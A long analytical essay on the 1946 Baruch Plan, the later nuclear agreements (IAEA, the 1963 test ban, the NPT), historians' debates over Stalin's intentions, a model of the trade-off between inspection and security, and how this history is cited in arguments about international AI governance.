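Eisenhower proposed a new international agency to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953, in the speech known as "Atoms for Peace". Countries with fissile material would give some of it to the agency, which would store and distribute it for medicine, farming and electric power. Contributions would be voluntary and could begin without worldwide inspection. Eisenhower hoped that regular gifts would leave less material for bombs. He noted in his diary that the United States could give two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position.

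Moscow was unenthusiastic at first. It wanted a promise not to use atomic weapons, and Molotov pointed out in 1954 that reactors for peaceful power would also make plutonium. In The New York Review of Books, a reviewer of Bundy's later book on nuclear policy reports the criticism that Eisenhower's proposal did not address the Soviet concern with limiting the numbers and uses of weapons.

The Soviet Union nevertheless joined the negotiations, and the IAEA's statute took effect on 29 July 1957. The statute required little of members, who kept their mines, enrichment plants, reactors and bombs. A country that received material or equipment through the agency had to promise not to use it for any military purpose and to let inspectors check. The agency could also inspect other projects if the countries concerned asked it to. If its board found a violation, it could cut off help and report the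 country to the Security Council, where any permanent member could veto action.

The two superpowers could accept this easily because the inspectors would visit countries that received help, and neither expected to need any. Both wanted influence in countries that hoped for reactors, and the Soviet Union had little to gain by leaving the agency to the Americans. The stock of fissile material that Eisenhower had imagined never became important because suppliers preferred to deal directly with customers.

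These direct deals spread knowledge and equipment that the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had wanted an international owner to control. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion in a reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, using heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use both peacefully, and it called the explosion peaceful. Even so, the IAEA has become the usual model for proposals for an international artificial intelligence agency.

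### The partial test ban of 1963

American officials rejected a separate test ban several times after 1952. In May 1954 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that a moratorium might hold back American missiles and discourage scientists, according to Merchant's *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs* (1954). But an American hydrogen bomb test that March had dropped radioactive ash on Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and public fear of fallout kept a ban under discussion.

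The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a nuclear test ban at Geneva in October 1958 and informally stopped testing. At first the Americans made a lasting ban conditional on progress in disarmament generally. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, an official named Farley defended dropping this condition. He argued that Soviet acceptance of effective controls would itself be a major step forward, and that the United States could withdraw if the Soviets obstructed the controls.

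The test-ban talks stalled over underground tests because instruments of the time could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, which the Soviets regarded as a cover for spying. Bundy (1961), in *Memorandum by the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, records that Kennedy planned to send his negotiator back to Geneva for about a week in August for one last attempt. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. By early 1963 the Soviets were offering three inspections a year, and the Americans were asking for seven.

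The three countries then left underground tests out of the treaty they signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and any other nuclear explosion that sent radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country that set it off. Each country would watch for violations with its own instruments, much as Fermi and Rabi had suggested in 1949. A country could withdraw with three months' notice. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

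The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 suited both superpowers because they could go on developing weapons by testing underground, which they did for more than 25 years. Neither had to admit inspectors or give up any bombs, and both hoped the treaty would hinder countries that were only beginning to test. It also reduced fallout, and it came after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments.

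### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By 1964 France and China had tested bombs as well. The Soviet government was especially anxious to keep nuclear weapons from West Germany, and the American government feared that many more countries would build them. In August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970.

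The treaty divides its members into those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 and those that had not. The first group promises not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others make them. The second promises not to acquire them and must let the IAEA check that it does not divert fissile material from peaceful uses to weapons. In return, all members keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline for doing so. Any member may leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

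The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave both superpowers what they wanted and required little of them. Other countries accepted permanent inspection, while the United States and the Soviet Union only had to keep doing what they mostly wanted to do already. But the treaty left enrichment and plutonium extraction under national control, even in countries without weapons. A member could lawfully build such plants, open them to inspectors and later withdraw from the treaty, which was the danger the 1946 consultants had wanted to avoid. France and China did not join until 1992, and India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined.

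The table compares these agreements with the ADA as the Baruch Plan described it.

| Subject | ADA, proposed in 1946 | IAEA, 1957 | Test ban, 1963 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | ADA controls them everywhere | National | Not covered | National |
| Enrichment and plutonium plants | ADA owns or manages them | National | Not covered | National |
| Existing bombs | The United States disposes of them once controls work | Not covered | Not covered | Five countries may keep them while negotiating |
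| Inspection | Worldwide, including searches for secret plants | Projects the agency helps, or that countries submit | None on the ground | All peaceful nuclear material in member countries without weapons |
| Response to violations | Penalties without a veto | End of assistance, and a report to the Security Council | Other members may withdraw | A report from the IAEA to the Security Council, where the veto applies |

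### Arsenals at the time of each agreement

The American figures below are the government's declassified counts. The Soviet figures are outside estimates, and the earliest may be too high, since Burr says the Soviet Union had only a handful of usable bombs at the end of 1951. The last column shows how many countries had tested a weapon by the end of each year.

| Year | Event | American warheads | Soviet warheads | Countries |
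|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | First Soviet test | 170 | 1 | 2 |
| 1952 | End of the UNAEC; first hydrogen device | 841 | About 50 | 3 |
| 1953 | Atoms for Peace speech | 1,169 | About 120 | 3 |
| 1957 | IAEA founded | 5,543 | About 650 | 3 |
| 1963 | Partial test ban | 28,133 | About 4,200 | 4 |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty signed | 29,561 | About 9,400 | 5 |
| 1970 | Treaty in force | 26,008 | About 11,600 | 5 |

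Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Most experts believe that Israel had also built a weapon by the late 1960s, which would bring the number of nuclear-armed states to six.

### Whether parity made agreement possible

One reading of this history is that agreement had to wait until the two sides were roughly equal. Once the Soviet Union had its own bomb, it no longer had to worry that a treaty would leave only the Americans knowing how to build one. Both sides could also accept the same obligation at the same time, as they did in the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, so neither had to go first.

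In 1963 the United States had between six and seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, so "parity" is a misleading word for their position. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack. The Soviet Union had close to enough warheads for that. A government that has reached this point, or expects to soon, can accept some limits even if its rival has more bombs.

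Oppenheimer's panel had argued about a similar idea in 1952. The minutes that Bundy sent to Dulles record the argument that leaders with large stockpiles would have to decide against war every time the question arose, and that sooner or later one might not. One member who was not fully persuaded asked whether atomic weapons might be the best deterrent to war. Others replied that any deterrent effect would survive if governments destroyed their stockpiles, because everyone would know that a long war would become atomic. The treaties of 1963 and 1968 left the large stockpiles in place and did little to remove the risk that a leader would one day choose war.

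Sufficiency alone also cannot explain the timing, because fourteen years passed between the first Soviet test and the test ban. In that time Stalin died, fallout became a political issue, the Cuban crisis brought the two countries close to war, and more countries built bombs. Any of these may have mattered as much as the size of the Soviet arsenal.

On the other reading, the superpowers could agree after 1949 only because they had stopped trying to solve the original problem. The ADA would have prevented large national arsenals. The later treaties regulated how countries tested weapons and who else could have them, while the two largest arsenals grew from 171 warheads in 1949 to nearly 39,000 in 1968. An essay in The New York Review of Books, written during the first American–Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons, called the Baruch Plan "the first of four lost opportunities" to control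 nuclear weapons. The phrase suggests that governments had further chances after the monopoly ended and wasted those too.

The record better supports the second reading as a description of what the treaties achieved, but it does not show that the Soviet bomb ruled out the stronger kind of agreement. Negotiations over the Atomic Development Authority had failed by early 1947, while the United States still had a monopoly. The Soviet arsenal did make a return to the idea much less likely, because there were soon two stockpiles to account for and two military establishments that relied on them.

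The United States might not have won even a modest treaty in 1946 by asking for less. A test ban or a non-proliferation treaty would have preserved the American monopoly, since the Soviet Union could not have finished a reliable bomb without a test. Reactions to the 1963 test ban treaty suggest how Stalin might have responded. The three countries that signed it in Moscow had all tested hydrogen bombs. France, which had not, refused to join. China, which was 14 months from its first atomic test, also refused and denounced the treaty as an attempt to keep the weapon for those who already had it.

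## How historians have judged the chance of agreement

Historians have long disagreed about whether a better American offer in 1946 could have won Soviet agreement to international control. Their answers have depended partly on which sources they could read. The first accounts relied mainly on public speeches and votes. Later historians read the American government's internal files and criticised many of the terms it had offered. Historians who have since used Soviet documents generally doubt that Stalin would have accepted any plan.

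### From Soviet refusal to American terms

In the early American account, the United States had offered to give up its greatest military advantage, ten members of the UNAEC had supported the offer, and the Soviet Union had turned it down. Truman took this view in January 1947, when he accepted Baruch's resignation and praised the plan's fairness. This account fitted a wider explanation of the Cold War. Resis (1988), in *Stalin, the Politburo, and the Onset of the Cold War, 1945-1946*, wrote that the conventional wisdom in the West, both official and academic, blamed Stalin's unlimited or unreasonable expansionism.

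Good evidence supported part of this account. Gromyko did reject the American plan, and the Soviet government never offered to let inspectors search freely for secret plants. But the vote was a poor measure of the plan's fairness, because most members of the commission were friendly to the United States and had no secret bomb programme to give up.

By the 1970s historians could read much of what American officials had written to one another. Barton Bernstein in *The Quest for Security* (1974), Gregg Herken in *The Winning Weapon* (1980) and Larry Gerber in a 1982 article on the Baruch Plan found that the plan's terms served to keep the American advantage. Zaidi and Dafoe, who regard Herken's book as the most detailed and reliable source, describe the plan's early survey of Soviet uranium as a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have stopped there with little loss. They also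 cite Herken's judgement that Baruch's team wanted only a deal that required no substantial American compromise. As an alternative view, they mention Shane Maddock's stronger claim (2010) that the plan was a deliberate propaganda ploy.

Bernstein also criticised the American scientists, who were best able to spot weaknesses in their government's plans for international control. He found that in 1946 they put far more thought into persuading Congress to put atomic energy under civilian control than into examining those plans.

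The American files are good evidence that officials wanted to keep the bomb until they felt safe without it, but much weaker evidence that a more generous offer would have succeeded, since the Soviet Union might have rejected that too. Not every historian thought the United States had been too grudging. John Lewis Gaddis argued that Truman lost bargaining power in late 1945 by committing himself to international control before the Soviet Union had offered anything.

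### Stalin's aims in the Soviet sources

David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) and Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008) drew on Soviet sources that earlier historians lacked. Zaidi and Dafoe rely on these books for most of their account of Stalin. After August 1945 he was fully committed to building a bomb. He did not seem to fear atomic weapons or an arms race, and he thought he could catch up with the United States or compensate with larger conventional forces. He treated scientific exchange as a way to extract American knowledge, and he opposed any inspection by foreign missions inside the Soviet Union.

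Craig and Radchenko also doubt that the Gromyko plan was a serious offer. They think the Soviet government expected the United States to refuse it and presented it for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme. If so, the plan is a poor guide to what Stalin would have accepted.

Soviet officials had reason to distrust the proposed ADA as well. Holloway quotes Dmitri Skobeltsyn, the physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, as writing in 1946 that any international body in control would be "in reality, probably… American". Skobeltsyn was urging his government to take a more active part in the talks, so he was not a hardliner.

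Stalin's messages from September 1945 suggest how he reacted to the American atomic monopoly. Pechatnov finds that he and Molotov went into the London meeting of foreign ministers with some hope of agreement. They knew that the bomb gave the Americans a new way to apply pressure, and Stalin's instinct was to reduce its value by being tougher than usual. On 12 September he told Molotov to concede nothing on Romania. The next day he added that they should not be afraid if the meeting ended without major decisions. These messages concern eastern Europe, but if Stalin thought this way, he would probably also have seen early concessions on uranium as giving in to American atomic pressure.

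Stalin still wanted some things from the United States. According to Resis, Stalin told visiting members of Congress that same month that a loan of six billion dollars would open the Soviet market to American goods. In a November speech, Molotov spoke hopefully about the wartime alliance but also promised that the Soviet Union would have atomic energy "and many other things, too". The Soviet leaders saw no contradiction between having good relations with Washington and having their own bomb.

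In cables from late 1946, Stalin and Molotov agreed to accept some form of international inspection. Holloway writes in his essay for the Wilson Center that their close attention to the talks does not mean they thought agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin was already building a bomb and wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. A reasonable-sounding alternative to the Baruch Plan would have helped him do this whether or not he meant it.

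### What Gromyko's recollection can prove

The most direct statement about Stalin's intentions comes from Gromyko. Forty years later, he was sure that Stalin would never have abandoned his plan to build a bomb. He added that Stalin knew perfectly well that Truman would keep America's bombs. Holloway takes the remark from a book that Gromyko's son Anatolii published in 2009.

Gromyko knew his instructions and had dealt with the men who wrote them. His remark also goes against his government's public position that it sincerely wanted to ban the bomb, and such admissions usually deserve more weight than statements defending the speaker's own side.

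But in 1946 Gromyko was a diplomat in New York, and Stalin had little reason to tell him how far he might eventually go toward an agreement. By the 1980s Gromyko also knew how the negotiations had ended, and he may have found it comforting to believe that nothing he said at the UNAEC could have changed the result.

The second half of his remark suggests that Stalin refused to give up his bomb partly because he was sure that Truman would keep the American ones. Gromyko did not say what Stalin would have done if something had changed that belief. Gromyko's recollection is fairly strong evidence that Stalin would have rejected the offers he received, but weaker evidence that he would have rejected every possible offer.

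### Zaidi and Dafoe's account of the failure

Zaidi and Dafoe accept both the criticism of American policy and the pessimism about Stalin. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and that removing any one of them would not have prevented it.

Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the failure partly to the problem itself. Any order of stages would favour one side, and any inspection thorough enough for the United States would look dangerous to the Soviet Union. They also point to Washington, where many officials wanted the bomb to make up for a shrinking army, thought it gave them diplomatic power, or expected to stay ahead for years. Groves believed the country could give up the bomb only once there was an enforceable way to outlaw war. Zaidi and Dafoe also cite Stalin's aims and the quarrels over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran. They blame muddled policymaking too,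 but they do not think fixing it would have been enough, and they add that even a signed agreement might soon have collapsed.

They think that only very different circumstances could have produced international control. For example, the Soviet Union might have accepted a junior place in the world, or it and the United States might have had fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia. A symmetrical bargain would have been easier to find if the two countries had been equal in both conventional and nuclear forces. Their leaders might have worried far more about the long-term dangers of an arms race. A successful American strike or threat might also have stopped the Soviet programme, though control achieved this way would hardly have been an agreement.

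Listing many causes can make a failure look more certain than it was. Zaidi and Dafoe write that their causes were interrelated, and that the structural obstacles tended to produce the confusion and the lack of support. If so, removing one cause might have weakened several others. For example, officials who had seen a workable sequence of stages might have supported international control more firmly.

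They also write that one large shock to how governments made decisions could have changed the outcome. This is compatible with their verdict only if "overdetermined" means that small improvements would have failed. They make a good case for that, but their case that no plausible large change would have mattered is weaker.

### The transparency–security trade-off

Zaidi and Dafoe take their argument about inspection from the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019). In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, although both would save money by doing so. They think the usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat, cannot be the whole one, because a country can prove that it is complying by letting its rival inspect it.

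In their model, one country might arm and the other might inspect it. If inspection revealed nothing except whether the first country was arming, the two could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. Perfect inspection would expose cheating at once, and the inspecting country could then respond as it would have without a treaty. Neither country would be weaker for having signed, and both would avoid the cost of an arms race.

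In practice inspectors may also learn where factories are, how well soldiers guard them and which weapons do not work. Coe and Vaynman therefore argue that inspection must be thorough enough to deter cheating, but must not reveal so much that the inspecting country would do better by attacking or starting an arms race.

They write the condition for deterring secret arming as:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

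τ is the chance that inspectors detect a secret effort to arm, and λ is the chance that the effort succeeds in a given period. S is the value the treaty creates by sparing both countries the cost of arming or war. W is what the cheating country could expect from a conflict once it had its new weapon, V is what it could expect if the treaty collapsed before then, k is the cost of the effort, and δ discounts future gains and losses. The left side is the expected loss if the treaty collapses, either because the new weapon appears or because inspectors catch the attempt. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, less its cost. τ must be high enough to meet this condition but low enough to keep the inspected country safe. If no value of τ does both, no treaty is possible.

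An example with illustrative numbers shows how this can happen. It simplifies the model to one choice by each country. Suppose the Soviet Union would gain 60 points by building a bomb undetected and lose 40 if inspectors caught it. If p is the chance of detection, its expected gain from cheating is 60(1 − p) − 40p, or 60 − 100p, so it would expect no gain from cheating once p reaches 60 per cent.

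Suppose also that keeping the treaty is worth 50 points to the United States. Without inspection, attacking Soviet plants is worth only 30 points, because American bombers do not know where to go. Better inspection gives them better targets, so the value of an attack rises to 30 + 50p. If p is above 40 per cent, the United States would do better by attacking.

| Chance of detection | Expected Soviet gain from cheating | American gain from attacking instead of keeping the treaty | Who has reason to break the treaty |
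|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | −10 | The Soviet Union |
| 40% | 20 | 0 | The Soviet Union |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | Both |
| 60% | 0 | 10 | The United States |
| 80% | −20 | 20 | The United States |

The Soviet Union will comply only if the chance of detection, p, is at least 60 per cent, but it is safe from attack only if p is no more than 40 per cent, so no level of inspection satisfies both sides. If inspectors revealed only half as much useful information, the value of an attack would be 30 + 25p, and the United States would have no reason to attack until p passed 80 per cent. Any level from 60 to 80 per cent would then satisfy both sides.

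In 1946 both countries could make bombs or learn to, so each would have needed to inspect the other. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to this case and find that no deal is possible if the trade-off is too severe for even one country.

#### How severe the trade-off was in 1946

Coe and Vaynman do not discuss the Baruch Plan, but parts of their theory make the plan's prospects look better than Zaidi and Dafoe suggest. They expect a ban on producing fissile material to need less intrusive inspection than a ban on turning it into weapons, because reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had concentrated on mines and plants for much the same reason.

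Other parts suggest that agreement was less likely. The trade-off is worse in a closed country, because inspectors can learn more that its rivals do not already know, and worse still if the sites have a role in military or internal security. The head of the Soviet secret police ran the bomb programme, often with prison labour. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given the United States enough information without looking like a mortal threat to the Soviet Union. Their judgement is reasonable, but nobody has measured how much access each side needed or could safely have given.

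American officials soon recognised the problem. In a 1951 estimate that Coe and Vaynman quote, the CIA wrote that more thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but would also expose more American secrets. It expected the United States to learn more than the Soviet Union about incidental matters, such as economic conditions, because so much of Soviet life was closed to foreigners. But it thought the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" on atomic research. Soviet inspectors at Hanford could have learned a great deal about making plutonium.

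One way around the trade-off is a neutral inspector that sees everything but reports only whether a country is complying. The ADA might have played this part, but only if both governments trusted its staff to keep quiet about everything else. Skobeltsyn's remark suggests that Moscow would not have trusted them. Such suspicions can be well founded. In the 1990s, according to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated the United Nations teams looking for weapons in Iraq and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting against Saddam Hussein.

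Technology can also make agreement easier. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to abolish their land-based intermediate-range missiles, after American officials devised a sensor for a missile factory's exit that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. In 1946, however, the UNAEC's experts doubted that instruments could even account for all the uranium inside a declared plant.

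### Removing one cause at a time

If the failure was overdetermined, it should still have happened had any one mistake been corrected or any one obstacle removed. Four hypothetical changes can test this claim.

If the United States had approached Stalin before Hiroshima, he would have had less to give up, because his programme was still small. An approach in 1944 would also have come before the mistrust that Zaidi and Dafoe trace to early 1945. Their examples do not include an early approach, but their main evidence does not rule it out, because it shows Stalin fully committed to the bomb only after August 1945. However, he had restarted Soviet work on fission in 1942 after learning of his allies' secret research, and a friendly message might have confirmed that he was right to do so. He would still have disliked inspectors, and the United States had no worked-out plan to offer. An early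 approach might have made the talks calmer, but there is little evidence that it would have led to international control.

Dropping the veto clause would have changed less. Like Acheson and Lippmann in 1946, Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto would have made no difference once a serious violation occurred. A historian they cite says Baruch had oversold the issue to the American public and left himself little room to compromise. But in its first detailed attack on his plan, *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, concentrated on the stages and asked why the United States could go on making bombs during most of them. Without the veto clause, Soviet diplomats would have had to spend more time on inspection and ownership, which would have revealed more about their real position but not necessarily changed it.

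By halting bomb production early, the United States would have answered *Pravda*'s question. A halt would have had little effect on its arsenal at first, since it made few bombs before 1948, though its plants were producing the material for more. Truman could have ordered one without a treaty, and so without the support of two-thirds of the Senate, although senators would have protested. This is the most practical of the changes open to the United States in 1946. But the existing bombs would have remained, and the Soviet Union would still have had to open its territory before anyone could check that it had stopped too. If Stalin had refused, the United States would have built fewer bombs but learned something useful about him.

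If Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, the man whose aims matter most in the pessimistic account would have been gone. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that Stalin's successors "might have chosen a more accommodating course toward the United States". Their speeches in the campaign for the Soviet elections of February 1946, which Resis describes, were not very accommodating. Beria called for greater military and economic strength. Georgy Malenkov, a possible heir, was the most combative and warned foreigners to stop trying to frighten the Soviet Union. These men were speaking for Stalin's approval, so their speeches are weak evidence of what they would have done without him. Resis also finds that two members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, publicly disagreed about the prospects for peace.

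A change of leader can help in another way. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that political upheaval in one country makes its rivals less sure of their old assumptions. A government that had expected only cheating may then think an agreement worth the risk, but Vaynman expects it to take that risk only with a high level of monitoring. The theory suggests that if Stalin had died in 1945, Washington might have been more willing to sign a treaty but would still have wanted inspectors.

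Two changes of leader offer a rough check on whether a different leader would have made agreement more likely. Roosevelt's death in April 1945 brought no agreement on the bomb. After Stalin died in March 1953, the Soviet Union tested a weapon that August, and the first limited agreements came some years later, though by then both countries had arsenals to protect. Neither case closely matches that of a new Soviet leader taking power while only the United States had the bomb.

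Zaidi and Dafoe's verdict therefore remains fairly convincing if only one thing is changed. Stalin would still have wanted a bomb after any of the three American changes, and after his death an agreement would still have required his successors to let foreigners into secret plants. Combined changes are harder to judge. An approach in 1944, followed by a halt in production once the war ended, would have given Stalin less reason to think the Americans meant to keep the bomb for themselves, a belief that mattered to him by Gromyko's account.

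### Incomplete records, partial agreements and a single case

The pessimistic view depends heavily on evidence about Stalin's intentions, which is incomplete. Zaidi and Dafoe write that their analysis was limited by the shortage of historical work on the Soviet side, and Coe and Vaynman found that internal Soviet discussions of inspection were not readily available. Historians have Stalin's messages to Molotov only for periods when the two men were apart. The messages about the UNAEC deal with what Molotov should say in public, so they reveal little about what Stalin might have accepted in private.

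In one of the documents that Holloway describes for the Wilson Center, dated 20 November 1946, the deputy foreign minister, Vladimir Dekanozov, told Stalin about a conversation with the American ambassador. The ambassador had said that Truman was interested in controlling atomic energy, and had asked to see Stalin when Stalin returned from his holiday. The request was not an offer, but it shows that the two governments could also talk privately, apart from the speeches in New York.

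Another objection is that the two governments argued almost entirely about complete control or a complete ban and hardly tried a smaller agreement. Coe and Vaynman's theory gives some support to those who think this was a mistake. It implies that limiting a country to a hundred bombs needs less inspection than limiting it to none, because a few hidden bombs matter much less in a world that already has hundreds. The Baruch Plan aimed at zero, so it required unusually thorough inspection. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s worked for a time without inspectors, partly because battleships take years to build and are very hard to hide.

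However, nothing in the Soviet programme was as visible as a battleship, and American intelligence did not know where the main plants were. A limit of a hundred bombs would also have meant letting Stalin build some, which no American official was offering in 1946. A joint pause in production would have been easier to defend at home but hard to verify. It is fair not to call agreement impossible, because a smaller deal might have been possible, but those who argue for one have to say which deal they mean and how each side would have checked compliance.

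The failure to reach agreement is weak evidence of how likely agreement was. If the chance of agreement in 1946 was one in five, failure was 80 per cent likely, and if it was one in a hundred, failure was 99 per cent likely, so a single failure does little to distinguish between the two. Zaidi and Dafoe accept that this history is only one observation, and they suggest studying the many decisions within it instead of relying on how it ended. This is sensible, and historians have learned most of what they know about Stalin and Baruch this way. But the decisions do not amount to many independent tests, because the same few people made most of them.

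A larger set of cases would help estimate the chance of agreement only if it included the failures. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, but that count leaves out the times when rivals negotiated and failed, and the times when they never tried.

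## The Baruch Plan in arguments about AI, 2014 to 2026

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have cited the Baruch Plan for more than a decade. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed it in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than people at almost everything. He asked what a country might do with a temporary but decisive lead in some technology, and used the American atomic monopoly as one example. The United States could have tried to turn its lead into a lasting world authority by threatening war, as Bertrand Russell suggested, or by agreement, as Baruch proposed.

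Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their 2021 history of the plan for people who may have to govern new technologies, especially AI. They chose this case because influential Americans had seriously considered giving up their country's monopoly, which is rare. Their most hopeful lesson is that a normally naive-sounding proposal can become official policy when a technology looks dangerous enough. They also warn that support for such a proposal may not last, and that a country can lose part of its lead by trying to cooperate. A plan may need backing from people who care mainly about national power, such as Groves, who signed the letter that accompanied the Acheson–Lilienthal Report in 1946.

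### From lessons to institutions

Later writers saw the ADA as a possible model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four international bodies that governments might create. One would develop advanced AI and give poorer countries access to it, and a footnote cites the ADA as an earlier design for an organisation that holds a dangerous technology.

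Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, took the idea further. They think only four arrangements could control what states do with AI in their military sectors:

- The leading countries keep the technology, stop it spreading and agree on how to use it, much as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- Every country accepts limits on AI development, and either states or an international body verify them by intrusive monitoring.
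- A single international organisation controls the most advanced AI. They call this an International Monopoly.
- One country or company gets so far ahead that it dominates everyone else.

They think it is too soon to say which of the first three is most feasible, but want governments to consider an International Monopoly again. As the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants saw in 1946, monitoring can be less invasive if only one body may do the dangerous work. In return, states would have to give up some sovereignty. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that such a body might discourage rivals without using force, by staying far ahead of them.

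An AI monopoly would lack one of the ADA's main protections, the long delay between seizing a plant and having an arsenal. A government that seized a data centre with an advanced AI system in it might be able to use the system the same day. The consultants' remedy was to spread plants among the major powers. Spreading data centres in the same way would put a working system within reach of each of them.

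Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, drew a more critical lesson in a 2025 study that Hatz summarises. They concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. If they are right, the name of one group campaigning for an AI treaty, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, is unlikely to appeal to governments that think they are behind in AI.

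Campaigners tend to tell the story more simply. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* says the plan failed because countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. The group considers giving up this kind of power largely symbolic and wants to make it politically easier. That is a doubtful reading of 1946, because the Soviet Union would have had to show foreigners its uranium and stop work on its bomb. The blog post *you need to know about the baruch plan*, dated 14 June 2026, eighty years to the day after Baruch's speech, retells the history as a parallel to a pause in AI development.

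*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The earlier works often concern the 1940s, while more recent ones tend to use the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later arms control. Hatz finds that their arguments seldom depend on the two technologies being closely alike. Some works borrow ideas such as deterrence. Others look for mistakes to avoid, or cite the Acheson–Lilienthal Report to show that serious people once considered equally radical schemes. Hatz therefore thinks that critics who list the differences between AI and nuclear weapons overlook much of the comparison's purpose.

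This defence works well for warnings, for example that a nuclear policy would fail for AI because software is easy to copy. It does not support citing 1946 as evidence that governments must agree early, because that argument requires the two cases to be alike in the ways that affect timing. Hatz also excluded works that discuss the comparison without examining a nuclear case or making recommendations, so the 43 that remained were likely to present the comparison as useful.

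### The argument for an early AI agreement

Applied to AI, the window argument has three premises:

1. Only a few governments or companies have the most dangerous capabilities.
2. Each new holder makes an agreement harder to reach.
3. A state that is behind will sign an agreement while it is still behind.

If all three are true, governments should reach an agreement before the capabilities spread.

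Many of the scholars who write about a window mean instead a period when people are shocked enough by a new danger to take radical proposals seriously. It closes when they get used to the danger, however many countries have the technology. Hatz reports Zaidi and Dafoe's view that such proposals got a serious hearing between 1944 and 1951 because the bomb had made such an impression and people felt they were in a crisis. That period began before the American monopoly and lasted until two years after it ended.

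#### Who has the capability

A few organizations control the most advanced AI, but they are not all in one country. Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that virtually all the major AI firms were American, Chinese or British, and that the nine firms on the best-known list were all American or Chinese. If one country ever had a monopoly on advanced AI, as the United States once had on atomic weapons, it had ended by then.

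Leads in AI have also been short. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that competitors could often match a new achievement within months, whereas the Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb test. In a 2022 study that Hatz describes, Toby Ord expected rivals to stay close behind even if an AI project were as secret as Los Alamos, because spies would pass on its main ideas.

The cost of computing keeps most organisations out. Emery-Xu and colleagues put it at about $100 million for many of the most advanced uses. But Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If C is the cost today, the cost after t years is:

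C × 10^(−t/2)

A model that costs $100 million to train would cost $10 million two years later and $1 million after four. This estimate is rough because it leaves out salaries and data, and the rate of decline may change.

Whether the first premise holds therefore depends on which AI systems are dangerous. If every system above some fixed level of ability is dangerous, the number of organisations that can build one will grow quickly, whoever is in the lead. If only the newest systems are dangerous, a few companies and countries could keep them to themselves for a long time. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the leaders might even pull further ahead, because good AI can help make better AI and customers move to the best product.

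It may also be hard to tell when AI capability has spread. A country either has an atomic bomb or does not, and a test settles the question. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the strategic value of AI comes by degrees. There may therefore be no single event, like the Soviet test of August 1949, that shows the capability has spread.

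#### Whether more holders make agreement harder

More holders mean more governments to persuade and more places to inspect. With AI, the additional holders may not be governments. Five countries could sign a treaty about bombs and account for all of them, but no treaty between governments will get back every copy of a model that a company has published for anyone to download. The second premise is therefore very strong for a ban on a capability that people can copy.

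It is weaker for agreements between states about how far to go. The nuclear agreements of 1957 to 1970 all came after the American monopoly ended, although they required much less of the superpowers than the ADA would have. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both gained by keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt that a broad agreement on AI is likely until the major powers reach a similar understanding of what would make AI stable between them.

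Emery-Xu and colleagues give another reason why having more nuclear-armed states can help. The tenth state to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power much less than the first, so governments have less to gain by cheating and less to fear if others cheat.

Waiting until rivals are equally matched might make them readier to agree, but it could also make an accident more likely before they do. In 2022, Eoghan Stafford and colleagues modelled races to develop risky technologies, and Hatz reports that they found these races particularly dangerous when competitors were closely matched. In their model, making a technology safer can even raise the total risk, because developers respond by releasing less mature systems sooner.

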